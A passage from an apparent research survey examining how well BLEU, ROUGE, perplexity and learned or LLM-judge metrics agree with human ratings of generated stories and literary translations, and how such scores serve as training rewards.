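The correlations support this explanation. ROUGE-1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with complexity, and story length alone had one of 0.50, so counting words would have predicted complexity almost as well as comparing the story with a reference. At the system level, the ratio of prompt length to story length had a correlation of 0.94 with complexity, slightly stronger than ROUGE-1's.

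To find out whether ROUGE-1 adds anything, one would hold length constant. The standard formula for this is the partial correlation,

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √( (1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²) )

where x is ROUGE-1, y the complexity rating and z the length. Chhun and colleagues did not report this calculation. If ROUGE-1 and length had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, which is a guess, the partial correlation would be about 0.14. At 0.8 it would be about 0.20. So there may be something left after length, but probably not much.

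The length effect may also partly explain why chrF was the best overlap score on individual stories, ahead of BLEU and ROUGE. chrF compares runs of characters instead of runs of words, so it gives partial credit for related forms such as "forgave" and "forgiving". Its correlation with complexity was 0.59, and its advantage over BLEU and ROUGE was statistically significant on every criterion except relevance. Chhun and colleagues therefore advised researchers to use better metrics than BLEU and ROUGE, and above all to rely on human ratings.

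chrF improves on BLEU by giving partial credit for word forms, but it also usually gives recall extra weight. Most of the other overlap scores among the top five for coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity were recall versions too. BLEU measures precision and gives no bonus for length beyond that of the reference, so chrF's lead over BLEU may come partly from scoring longer stories higher.

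Two simple counts did as well as much more elaborate metrics. The share of a story's words that do not occur in the prompt had the highest Pearson correlation with surprise (0.33), and the share of three-word runs that repeat had the highest with coherence (0.38). Chhun and colleagues give only absolute values, so the direction has to be inferred, but presumably readers found repetitive stories less coherent. The lead over the next-best metrics was tiny and not statistically significant, and it disappeared on the rank-based coefficients. Even so, this is a poor result for the elaborate metrics. The result for repetition also reflects the period, because the systems of 2022 often got stuck in loops and counting repeats could identify the stories that had failed.

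### OpenMEVA: BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity on the same stories

HANNA did not include ordinary perplexity. *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested all three kinds of score on 1,000 five-sentence stories and 1,000 longer ones of about 230 words. The stories came from five systems, two of them based on GPT-2.

The raters saw seven stories for each prompt: the five generated ones, a human one and one that the researchers had deliberately damaged. They rated each story from 1 to 5 overall, taking points off for repetitive plots, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes. One story about a father who likes watermelon lost two points because it kept repeating "He ate it all". Another lost two because the father asked the narrator to be his son. Ratings made this way measure how well a story avoids such faults, which is only the lower end of literary quality.

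Guan and colleagues also threw out the work of any rater who gave the human story less than 4 or the damaged one more than 2. This removed 39% of the submissions for the short stories and 75% for the longer ones. The table gives each score's Pearson correlation with the remaining ratings. The sign is reversed for perplexity, so a positive number means readers preferred the more predictable stories.

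| Score | Five-sentence stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 (sign reversed) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 trained on similar stories (sign reversed) | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| UNION, a learned metric | 0.41 | 0.33 |

With 1,000 stories, the margin of error for each correlation is about ±0.06, which rules out anything but a very slight relation between the raters' judgments and BLEU or ROUGE-L. Yang and Jin, who reviewed results on the shorter stories, also found very low correlations for both scores. But some learned metrics that also use a reference agreed with the raters fairly well, so Yang and Jin did not conclude that references are useless. That evidence suggests BLEU and ROUGE-L fail more because they match words than because they use a reference.

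BLEU and ROUGE-L did worse here than ROUGE-1 did in HANNA. The calculations differ because Guan and colleagues pooled all the prompts, asked for one overall rating, and did not include a plain count of recovered words. If ROUGE-1 did well in HANNA largely because of length, it is not surprising that BLEU and ROUGE-L did not match it here.

A later paper, *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025), reports strong correlations between human ratings and both BLEU and ROUGE-L, but the agreement is about how much the stories differ from one another. Its raters rewarded diversity, and it uses the two scores to measure similarity, with lower values counting as better, so its findings only seem to contradict the results above.

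Perplexity's correlation of 0.25 to 0.30 with the ratings accounts for only 6% to 9% of their variation, and it comes mostly from stories with chaotic scenes. Guan and colleagues sorted the bad stories by type of failure and tested how well each score distinguished each type from reasonable stories. For the short stories, perplexity had correlations of 0.52 and 0.59 with the presence or absence of chaotic scenes, depending on the version of GPT-2. It had no significant correlation with repetitive plots in either collection.

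The researchers also damaged human-written stories in one respect at a time. When they repeated a phrase or a sentence, unmodified GPT-2 tended to give the damaged version a lower perplexity, which counts as a better score. Swapping cause and effect made almost no difference to perplexity in the longer stories (correlation 0.04). Misspelling fewer than 2% of the words had a much larger effect (correlation about 0.4), although a reader would forgive the typos sooner than a plot in which the effect comes before its cause.

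Perplexity also agreed with readers partly because it distinguished between systems. When the comparison was limited to 200 short stories by a single system, the correlation for GPT-2 trained on similar stories fell from 0.28 to between 0.12 and 0.25, depending on the system. For the longer stories, it fell from 0.30 to between 0.05 and 0.15.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DELTASCORE*, tested metrics on stories from slightly later systems, including GPT-3. BLEU and two other measures of similarity to a reference generally had the lowest correlations with crowdworkers' ratings. The paper also reports results for average log-probability, which ranks stories in the reverse order of perplexity. When the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model computed these scores, their Kendall correlations with PhD students' ratings were between 0.17 and 0.35. Logicality was the easiest quality to predict, and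 interestingness was among the hardest, at about 0.2.

Their own method scores the same story twice, once as written and once with its words in random order, and subtracts:

DELTASCORE = average log-probability of the story − average log-probability of the shuffled story

Shuffling a story keeps its vocabulary and length but destroys nearly everything else. With the language model OPT, subtracting the shuffled story's score from the original's raised the correlation with readers' ratings of interestingness in the five-sentence stories from 0.16 to 0.30, and with coherence from 0.31 to 0.44. Xie and colleagues suggest that the subtraction works by cancelling the effects of word frequency and text length. If so, plain perplexity is a worse guide than it needs to be, because it penalises rare words, as it does metaphor.

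### Stories by current models

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi tested much better machine fiction. They took 100 human stories from WritingPrompts and had five language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and one each from DeepSeek and Mistral) write 20 stories each from other prompts on the forum. A group of 115 volunteers, who did not know which stories were human, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, including creativity, originality, surprise, effectiveness and value.

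The study's seven automatic metrics included perplexity but not BLEU or ROUGE, so it gives direct evidence only about perplexity. Most of the 77 correlations between metrics and ratings lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The researchers computed perplexity with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its strongest correlations were −0.23 with effectiveness and −0.21 with elaboration (richness of detail). Readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories, as in OpenMEVA, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank.

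The strongest correlation was 0.29, between elaboration and a measure of repetitive sentence structure. The Creativity Index, a distant relative of BLEU, had a correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity. It searches a huge collection of web text for runs of five to twelve words from the story and credits the words outside any match, whereas BLEU rewards overlap.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's stories about sequences of film images had substantially higher perplexity than language models' stories about the same images. If readers also rate the two groups differently, combining them in one sample can make perplexity correlate with the ratings merely because both differ between the groups. Tutone and colleagues therefore also analysed the groups separately. Among the human stories, perplexity still had weak negative correlations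 with almost every quality, most strongly with fluency and effectiveness. The correlations were negligible among the AI stories. This fits the earlier evidence that perplexity mainly detects rough or confusing writing, since amateur stories from a forum vary much more in polish than current models' stories do.

The same study had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rate every story on the same eleven qualities. The model received one story and one definition at a time so that, for example, its rating of a story's fluency could not influence its rating of the story's originality. The table compares some of its average ratings with the readers'.

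| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | LLM judge, human stories | LLM judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers rated the two groups of stories much alike. Only authenticity and elaboration differed significantly, both in favour of the AI stories. The LLM judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. On six of them it gave every AI story full marks, so those ratings can't be used to compare one AI story with another.

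The judge favoured a style that current models share, or perhaps just their polish. Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but that is not quite right because none of the five models that wrote the stories was a Llama model.

The judge's ratings did vary on the human stories, where their Kendall correlation with readers' ratings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge also tended to give lower ratings to stories that were harder for it to predict. Perplexity computed with the judge model correlated negatively with its ratings for all eleven qualities, including novelty and surprise.

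Several features of the study weaken the evidence. Each story averaged only about 2.2 ratings, and the researchers tried only one judge model. Of the 115 raters, 105 were native Italian speakers. Raters could read the stories in English or Italian, but Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. Those who read the translations were therefore rating human plots in machine-written prose, which might help explain why the two groups seemed so similar.

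### Could the raters be the problem?

A defender of automatic scores could reply that readers also disagree with one another. Chhun and colleagues measured how reliable the average rating from three raters was in HANNA. A value of 1 would mean that another three raters would produce the same ranking, and 0 would mean that the ratings were pure noise. The values ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity.

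Noise in the ratings limits the correlation that any score can reach. By a standard result in test theory, even a perfect measure of what the raters have in common would correlate with their average only at about the square root of the reliability. The table shows each limit for HANNA next to the best story-level correlation among the 72 metrics.

| Criterion | Reliability of the ratings | Approximate ceiling | Best metric's correlation |
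|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The objection has some force. The best correlation with surprise was 0.33, but the maximum possible was about 0.53. The best metrics reached between 56% and 79% of their maximums. Those percentages are probably too high, because the best of 72 results usually overstates how well that metric would do on new stories. BLEU is not the best metric in any row, and much of the figure for complexity is due to length.

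Disagreement between raters cannot explain the results in OpenMEVA. Agreement was 0.77 for the short stories and 0.71 for the longer ones, so a score could have reached a correlation above 0.8 with the ratings, but BLEU's was about zero. Rejecting so many submissions certainly raised the agreement, but removing careless raters should also have raised the correlation for any score that measured something the remaining raters cared about. Tutone and colleagues' study is more open to the objection because it had about two ratings per story, so a moderate relation could easily look weak.

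Some disagreement between readers reflects differences in taste. Yang and Jin point out that people tend to disagree most about subjective qualities such as interestingness and character development, and they recommend research on evaluation for individual tastes. A middling average rating may match no reader's opinion, as with the Goodreads averages of difficult novels, and a score that matched the average perfectly would then be wrong about every reader.

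HANNA's ratings came from crowdworkers, who received $0.28 to read a prompt and two stories and give six ratings. The researchers expected this to take 90 to 120 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, two minutes is enough for about 500 words. Some of the stories broke off mid-sentence, and raters were told to ignore this. Xie and colleagues found that PhD students and crowdworkers gave similar ratings, which suggests that crowdworkers were not simply careless, but neither group consisted of literary critics.

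The rating scales also favour certain kinds of fiction. Under HANNA's instructions, a story with an extremely simple setting and only one or two characters gets a 1, the lowest mark, for complexity, even if the writer leaves a great deal unsaid. Ernest Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", in which a couple talk at a railway station and never name the operation they are discussing, could easily get that mark.

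## Do the scores work in literary translation, where a reference exists?

Literary translation is the fairest test of BLEU on literature because BLEU was built for translation, a professional's published version can serve as the reference text, and the source fixes the plot, the characters and the order of events. BLEU still does poorly, so the openness of story prompts cannot be the only reason it fails on generated fiction.

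If BLEU worked well on literary translation, that would be only weak evidence that it works on original fiction, because a translator does not have to invent a plot or decide what a symbol will mean. A close translation of a dull novel can score as well as a close translation of a masterpiece. A bad result on translation is more informative, since a story's wording can vary even more than a translation's.

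### Published translations against Google Translate

The largest direct test is in Thai, Karpinska and colleagues (2022), *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature*. They collected 121,385 paragraphs from 118 novels in 19 languages, each with at least two human translations into English, and added a version by Google Translate. They scored each human translation and Google's version against the same references, which were the other human translations of the paragraph.

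Google's translations averaged 27.6 out of 100 on BLEU and the human ones 26.4. Google's version scored higher in 61.8% of the paragraphs. Three professional literary translators, working from French, German and Russian, compared 150 pairs without knowing that one version came from a machine. They preferred the human translation 84% of the time. Three experts in English writing and editing, who did not see the originals, preferred it 85% of the time.

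BLEU's average was higher for the human translations in 12 of the 19 languages, but it was higher for Google's in French, Russian and German, which supplied nearly four fifths of the paragraphs. These are also the languages in which the professionals disagreed with BLEU.

A literal machine translation can score higher than a good human one when each is compared with another human translation. Suppose every phrase has one routine rendering, and two translators each use it 70% of the time, independently of each other. Otherwise they choose their own wordings, which never coincide. Their versions then match on 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the phrases, while a machine that always chooses the routine rendering matches either translator on 70%. The real gap is much smaller, partly because the machine also makes mistakes.

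The professionals classed 48.4% of the errors they found in Google's translations as too literal. Others involved choosing the wrong sense of a word. In a passage from Émile Zola, the housekeeper La Teuse mixes plaster, but Google wrote that she "ruined the plaster", because the French verb can mean "mix" or "ruin".

Thai and colleagues note that later translators may have consulted earlier versions. That would raise the overlap between human translations, yet Google still scored higher. They also discarded paragraphs with a BLEU score below 5 to remove passages that did not correspond, which may have removed some very free translations too.

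### How do researchers identify a creative shift?

A preference for one version doesn't show which choices made it better. Some translation researchers therefore mark units of creative potential, places in the source text where a routine translation may not work, such as metaphors, idioms and wordplay. They count each solution as a creative shift if the translator departs from the original, or as a reproduction if the translator keeps the original idea and form or uses an established equivalent.

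*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) gives the example of "Sally had emerged from her book", translated into Catalan, where "had emerged" is the marked unit. The human translator wrote that Sally had lifted her head, which changes the form and makes the movement more explicit. The machine and a post-editor (a translator who corrects machine output) both kept the original image.

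The table shows how many words of each rendering match the reference, a human translation. The last row is an invented alternative.

| Catalan rendering | Meaning | Type | Matching words |
|---|---|---|---|
| havia aixecat el cap | had lifted her head | Creative shift (reference) | 4 of 4 |
| havia emergit | had emerged | Reproduction | 1 of 2 |
| havia sortit | had come out | Reproduction | 1 of 2 |
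| havia alçat la vista | had looked up | Creative shift (invented) | 1 of 4 |

"Had looked up" departs from the original in much the same way as the reference does, but has a lower single-word precision than either routine rendering. None of the three alternatives shares a bigram with the reference. As with new metaphors, a creative shift raises the BLEU score only if the reference contains the same one. If the post-editor's version were the reference, the human translator's solution would match on one word in four and the machine's on one in two.

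Departing from the original is not enough to make a translation good, so Gerrits and colleagues also count errors. Professional literary translators marked the errors, weighted by severity, and gave "kudos" for especially good solutions. The creativity index combines these counts:

creativity index = 100 × (creative shifts / units of creative potential − (error points − kudos) / words in the source)

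For example, Amy Lowell's poem "A Bath" has 172 words and, judging by the published scores, 24 marked units. The human translation into Dutch has 12 creative shifts, 3 error points and 3 kudos, so its index is 100 × (12/24 − (3 − 3)/172), or 50. The post-edited version has 8 shifts, 8 error points and 4 kudos, which gives 31. The machine version has 5 shifts, 48 error points and 1 kudos, which gives about −6. One creative shift in this poem is worth about as much as seven error points.

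### Does BLEU track creativity?

The full experiment used six texts of roughly 100 to 180 words: a poem, part of a short story and part of a thriller in English, and the same three genres in Russian. Experienced literary translators produced one human and one post-edited version of each text, and GPT-4o, prompted to translate creatively, produced the machine version. The results cover 27 translations, from English into Dutch and Catalan and from Russian into Dutch.

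BLEU has no scores for the human versions because they served as the references.

| Languages | BLEU: post-edited | BLEU: machine | Creativity: human | Creativity: post-edited | Creativity: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Dutch | 37.8 | 31.4 | 62.2 | 28.9 | −15.9 |
| English to Catalan | 16.0 | 14.6 | 30.0 | 15.2 | −31.6 |
| Russian to Dutch | 20.3 | 14.5 | 60.1 | 32.2 | −50.8 |

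The post-edited versions had the higher BLEU score in all three averages, matching the professionals' ranking. The gap in creativity looks far larger than the gap in BLEU, but the two scales are different, so the size of the gaps proves little. The individual texts are more informative. Post-editing had the higher creativity index for all nine combinations of text and target language, but the higher BLEU score for only six. For the English thriller in Dutch, the two versions had similar BLEU scores, 37.6 and 36.5.

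Gerrits and colleagues also correlated nine automatic metrics with the professional annotations. The highest correlation with the number of creative shifts was 0.2, for both BLEU and chrF2, a version of the character-based chrF. Four metrics had negative correlations. Agreement on errors was a little better, with a maximum of 0.39 for BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. The study did not test ROUGE or perplexity.

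BLEU could score only 18 of the translations, and with so few, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The study therefore gives no good evidence that BLEU detects creativity, but it doesn't rule out a moderate correlation either.

The human translations were the most creative, but BLEU didn't score them because they served as the reference. The experiment therefore shows how BLEU ranks post-edited and machine versions by their closeness to one translator's solutions, but not how it would rank that translator against a machine. Thai and colleagues tested that by using several human translations.

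The data may also contain a technical fault. The two Catalan versions of the English thriller scored only 0.4 and 0.5 on BLEU, which is very low for translations of the same passage. On a separate metric that compares translations with the source, the human version scored 1.0, while every other translation in the study scored at least 15.8. A misaligned human text could explain both results. The annotations have a weakness too, because the translator who wrote the human version usually marked the errors in the other two and may have been hard on solutions unlike their own.

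Agreement between the metrics and the professionals was much higher for thrillers than for poems, both for creative shifts and for the overall index. The thrillers also contained fewer creative shifts, so the metrics may work best where a translation needs the least creativity. But only six translations in each genre had BLEU scores, and two of the six thriller translations were from the suspect thriller.

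The researchers also used GPT-5.2 to mark errors. It flagged 15 of the 38 solutions that had earned kudos, including a Dutch rendering of "inwardly assenting" as, roughly, "tacitly had to agree". It also flagged a translator's change from an American "second floor" to a Dutch "first floor", which is the same storey because Europeans start counting above the ground floor. It did not flag the machine's literal "second floor", which is one storey too high.

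### Metaphor and wordplay in classic novels

*Beyond Reproduction* (Zhang, Eger and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of creative shifts, suggests why rewarding routine wording favors machine translations. It gave language models two related tasks based on classic English novels. The first tested comprehension with 299 true-or-false claims about the meaning of passages from 11 books. The second tested how the models translated metaphors, wordplay, idioms and similar units in 20 passages from eight of the books.

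In one unit from *Jane Eyre*, Jane looks up from her book and studies "the aspect of that winter afternoon". A Dutch version has her turn her attention to "die wintermiddag" ("that winter afternoon"). The annotators counted this as a creative shift, so a creative shift can make a phrase plainer.

Two trained annotators judged 398 translated units in Chinese and 374 in Dutch, some produced by human translators and others by language models. In Chinese, they rated 59% of the human translations as both highly acceptable and at least moderately creative, compared with 23% for the three most creative models. The models' translations were often acceptable but literal. The difference was smaller in Dutch, at 22% and 15%, and the models had slightly more translations rated highly acceptable overall. The study suggests that the age of some human translations may have lowered their ratings.

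To compare 23 models, Zhang and colleagues had another language model label the Chinese translations, and used a simpler score:

creativity score = (creative shifts − unacceptable solutions) / units of creative potential

The human translations scored 0.246. The best model, Mistral-Large, reached 0.167, and only two others exceeded 0.1 under any of the four prompts. Yet the models showed strong comprehension, scoring from about 0.85 to 0.94 out of 1 on the first task. The automatic labels are more reliable for comparing models than for judging a single phrase.

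Encouraging the models to be creative helped only modestly. Some, including DeepSeek-V3.2, did worse with more freedom because they added material that the source did not support. Zhang and colleagues did not test BLEU, but a metric based only on distance from the routine translation would reward these additions, just as rewarding improbable wording favours nonsense over metaphor.

### Do readers and newer translation metrics agree?

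Translators may value creative solutions that ordinary readers never notice. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, therefore asked 15 avid readers to compare published English translations of 15 recent novels, originally written in French, Polish and Japanese, with machine versions. Two AI agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, translated, reviewed and revised the text to produce the machine versions. The resulting dataset is called LAIT (Literary AI Translation).

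Two readers evaluated each book. They first read about 8,000 words in both versions and preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which was not statistically significant. At least a day later, they compared the same text in passages of about 300 words. This time they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%), which was significant.

The machine translation of Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye* has "his legs refuse obedience" where the human translation has "your legs won't do what they're told to". One reader understood the machine's phrase but found the human one much easier and more natural. Overall, readers marked more than twice as much poor wording in the machine translations as in the human ones.

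After reading both versions, the readers identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 cases, close to chance, so they were not simply rewarding the version they knew to be human. They preferred the machine version in 4% to 88% of passage comparisons, depending on the book, and both readers of *Hooked: A Novel of Obsession* consistently preferred it.

Ferstler and colleagues tested three metrics that compare a translation with its source and need no reference. COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE are learned metrics. LiTransProQA, built for literary translation, has a language model answer questions based on the standards of professional literary translators. The study did not include BLEU. Each book had one published translation, so the human version would have been its own reference, like the human stories in HANNA.

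All three metrics gave the machine translation a better score. The table gives average scores for the 300-word passages and each metric's Kendall correlation with the readers' preferences, where a positive value would mean agreement.

| Metric | Human | Machine | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiTransProQA (higher is better) | 0.920 | 0.996 | −0.12 |
| COMETKiwi (higher is better) | 0.722 | 0.760 | −0.32 |
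| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 8.657 | 8.347 | −0.08 |

COMETKiwi had the strongest relation with the readers' preferences, but it tended to give higher scores to the translations they liked less. The machine translations' near-perfect score on LiTransProQA is partly due to the translation pipeline, which had used a modified version of that metric to check and revise each passage. This does not explain the other two results.

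LiTransProQA also did badly in the experiment by Gerrits and colleagues, where nothing suggests that the machine translations had been revised to raise their LiTransProQA scores. It scored the machine version above the post-edited one in six of nine cases, although the post-edited version was always higher on the professionals' creativity index. BLEU made the same mistake in three cases. The texts were very short, and LiTransProQA may do better on longer ones. *MAS-LitEval* (2025) proposes another specialised approach, in which separate language-model agents assess different aspects of a literary translation.

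A metric that compares a translation with its source may penalise natural English. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) analysed 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels. They measured fluency by how closely a paragraph's grammatical patterns resembled those of untranslated prose, and faithfulness by COMETKiwi. After they controlled for paragraph length, the two measures were negatively correlated in both human translations and Google's. The correlation was weaker, and often not significant, for TranslateGemma, a newer system. Griebel and Underwood suggest a real trade-off between fluency and faithfulness, but COMETKiwi may also give natural renderings low scores when they are faithful.

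### Does the result depend on how people judge?

Human ratings can also fail to distinguish a good literary translation from a competent machine one. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025) compares several ways of collecting such ratings. Its dataset, LITEVAL-CORPUS, contains 188 paragraphs with published human translations and the output of nine machine systems, in four language pairs involving English, German and Chinese.

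Four students used three methods. In the first, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they marked errors and a formula subtracted points for each one:

MQM score = −(25 × passages not really translated + 5 × major errors + minor errors) / number of sentences

In the second method, they rated each translation's overall quality from 0 to 6, with particular attention to style. In the third, best-worst scaling, they saw four or five versions side by side and picked the best and the worst. Professional translators also used the 0-to-6 scale on some of the paragraphs. The table shows how often the human translation ranked above those of the strongest machine systems under each method.

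| Method | Human translation preferred |
|---|---|
| Students counting errors (MQM) | 42.7% |
| Students rating from 0 to 6 | 42.5% |
| Students choosing the best and worst | 82.1% |
| Professionals rating from 0 to 6 | 94.4% |
| GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge that counts errors | 5.4% |
| The same judge with instructions for literature | 9.6% |

Error counting gives a translation without errors a score of zero, and no translation can score higher, however well it reads. The students found no errors in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations, but many of these were still weaker in wording or style than the human ones. A professional who leaves something out to improve a sentence can lose points for it.

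These results also bear on BLEU's original evidence, because the raters in that test were not professional translators either. Ratings from such raters would be a weaker test of a score today, when the best machine translations are fluent and the remaining differences are often stylistic.

A metric can also agree with human judgements that are a poor guide to literary quality. GEMBA-MQM's correlations with the students' error counts ranged from 0.41 to 0.59, better than those of the other metrics Zhang and colleagues tested. Yet it put the human translation first only 5.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not test BLEU because they compared only metrics that work without a reference.

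The percentages assume that the published translation is the best version. This assumption is reasonable on average, and the professionals' ratings support it, but it can be wrong for a particular book, as the readers of *Hooked* showed. A method that always chose the human translation would score 100% on this test without measuring quality.

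## Can these scores still be useful for fiction?

BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity can still be useful for fiction when they aren't used to judge individual stories. On HANNA, BLEU and ROUGE ranked whole systems fairly well, even though their scores for individual stories were unreliable. The best recent case for the scores comes from training, where researchers use a score to improve a program rather than to grade its finished work.

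### Why can a weak score still train a program?

In reinforcement learning, a program produces several outputs for the same prompt, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes outputs like those with higher rewards more likely. Suppose the formula picks the better of two stories 55% of the time. That would barely help an editor choose between two manuscripts. But over 10,000 comparisons, the formula would push the program in the right direction about 5,500 times and the wrong direction about 4,500 times, so the program should slowly improve.

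This works only if the errors are random. If the formula consistently scores stock phrases too highly, the errors accumulate and the program learns to write stock phrases. A score used as a reward can therefore be much noisier than one used as a grade, but consistent bias does more damage in a reward.

### Rewarding plans that make the real chapter likelier

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a program to plan the next chapter of a novel. Its reward is how much the plan helps a language model predict the chapter that the novelist actually wrote. They used 30 novels from 2024 or later, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them before. Of these, 22 were for training, four for choosing between versions and four for the final test. For each chapter, the method works as follows:

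1. The program receives a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one.
2. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan, 16 times over.
3. A second copy of the model, which never changes during training, computes the perplexity of the real chapter with and without each plan.
4. Each plan earns a reward that depends on how far it lowers the perplexity.
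5. Training shifts the program towards the plans that earned more than the others in their group.

The quantity behind the reward is

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

A plan scores 0 if it improves perplexity by less than 0.05%, 0.5 from there up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. These percentages apply to every token, so small improvements add up over a chapter. If perplexity falls by 2%, from 20 to 19.6, the average surprisal per token falls by about 0.02 nats. Over 2,500 tokens, roughly the average chapter length in this collection, that adds up to about 50 nats, which makes the chapter about 10^22 times as probable.

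This design avoids the main fault of grading stories by perplexity. The scored text is always the novelist's, so the program cannot earn a reward by writing bland or repetitive chapters. The design also eases the one-to-many problem because, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, the reward measures support for the real continuation without assuming that it is the only valid one. But a plan for a different and better chapter would still earn nothing if it made the real one harder to predict.

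To test the result, Gurung and Lapata had the unchanged copy write chapters from the trained program's plans. They compared these with three other sets: chapters the same model wrote without a plan, chapters it wrote from an untrained model's plan, and chapters by a model fine-tuned to predict the real chapters word by word. People who work in creative writing read the story material and two versions of a chapter, then chose between them. Each comparison covered 20 chapters, with one judgment per chapter.

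| Alternative | Preferred the trained plan | Preferred the alternative | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Untrained plan | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The comparison with untrained plans isolates the effect of the reward, but its result is the least conclusive. If readers had no real preference, a result of at least 11 to 6 would occur about one time in six. The advantage over having no plan is more convincing, especially for creativity, where the trained plans won 13 to 3. On character, however, readers preferred the chapters without a plan by 8 to 7. With a smaller model of 3 billion parameters, the overall result against no plan was only 9 to 8. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the novelist's real chapter to any generated one.

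The perplexity improvement had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the readers' preferences across 60 judgments, about as weak as perplexity's agreement with readers in OpenMEVA. That correlation may still have been enough for training, which used 1,004 chapters with 16 plans each.

The results by genre are harder to interpret. A novel can count towards more than one genre in this table.

| Genre | Improvement, untrained plans | Improvement, trained plans | Readers: trained plan / no plan / tie |
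|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% | 1.68% | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| Fantasy | 0.50% | 1.11% | 4 / 4 / 2 |
| Romance | 0.27% | 0.91% | 2 / 2 / 1 |
| Historical | −0.33% | 0.60% | 6 / 2 / 2 |

Gurung and Lapata report that their method helps most in science fiction and fantasy. Readers were unanimous about science fiction, but they judged only five chapters, all from one novel. They were evenly split on fantasy. They liked the historical chapters better, even though perplexity improved least there.

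A higher reward also doesn't mean the plan is better written. For a chapter of Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, the untrained model's plan began with garbled citations but set out the scenes in order, and it lowered perplexity by 1.50%. The trained model's plan lowered perplexity by 2.58%, but drifted to the end of the novel and repeated variations on "The chapter ends with a sense of closure". These flaws may not matter much in a plan that no reader sees, but they would matter if the model wrote the story directly.

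*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) later reused the reward while making the model's reasoning much shorter. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar reward to writing tasks in general, giving the model a higher reward when its reasoning and answer make a reference answer more probable. The model scored 72.89 on a creative writing benchmark, compared with 71.92 before this stage of training and 71.47 when an LLM judge supplied the reward instead. Jiang and colleagues used perplexity because they considered LLM judges biased, but LLM judges also produced these benchmark scores, so the small gain is not evidence that readers would prefer the writing.

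### Can BLEU work as a reward?

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU to train models to follow the kind of general instructions people give a chatbot. The paper first tested BLEU on 889 prompts for which users had chosen between two answers. With reference answers from five language models, BLEU matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

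BLEU's success here depends on the kind of request. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score shared the figure of 6.1 billion and the language labels with the reference. A good answer to such a prompt has to contain particular facts in a particular format, so overlap with a good reference is informative. Most story prompts don't require a specific answer like 6.1 billion.

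Using BLEU as a training reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for the reward model and 35.3 for random rewards. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of outputs without knowing which model had produced which, and judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

Chang and colleagues tested creative writing only on a small scale. On one benchmark's creative tasks, an LLM judge gave the BLEU-trained model 66.7 and the one trained with the reward model 67.2. BLEU training did worse with a smaller model (58.4 against 61.5) and better with a third (66.4 against 63.3). They conclude that training on BLEU does not compromise creativity.

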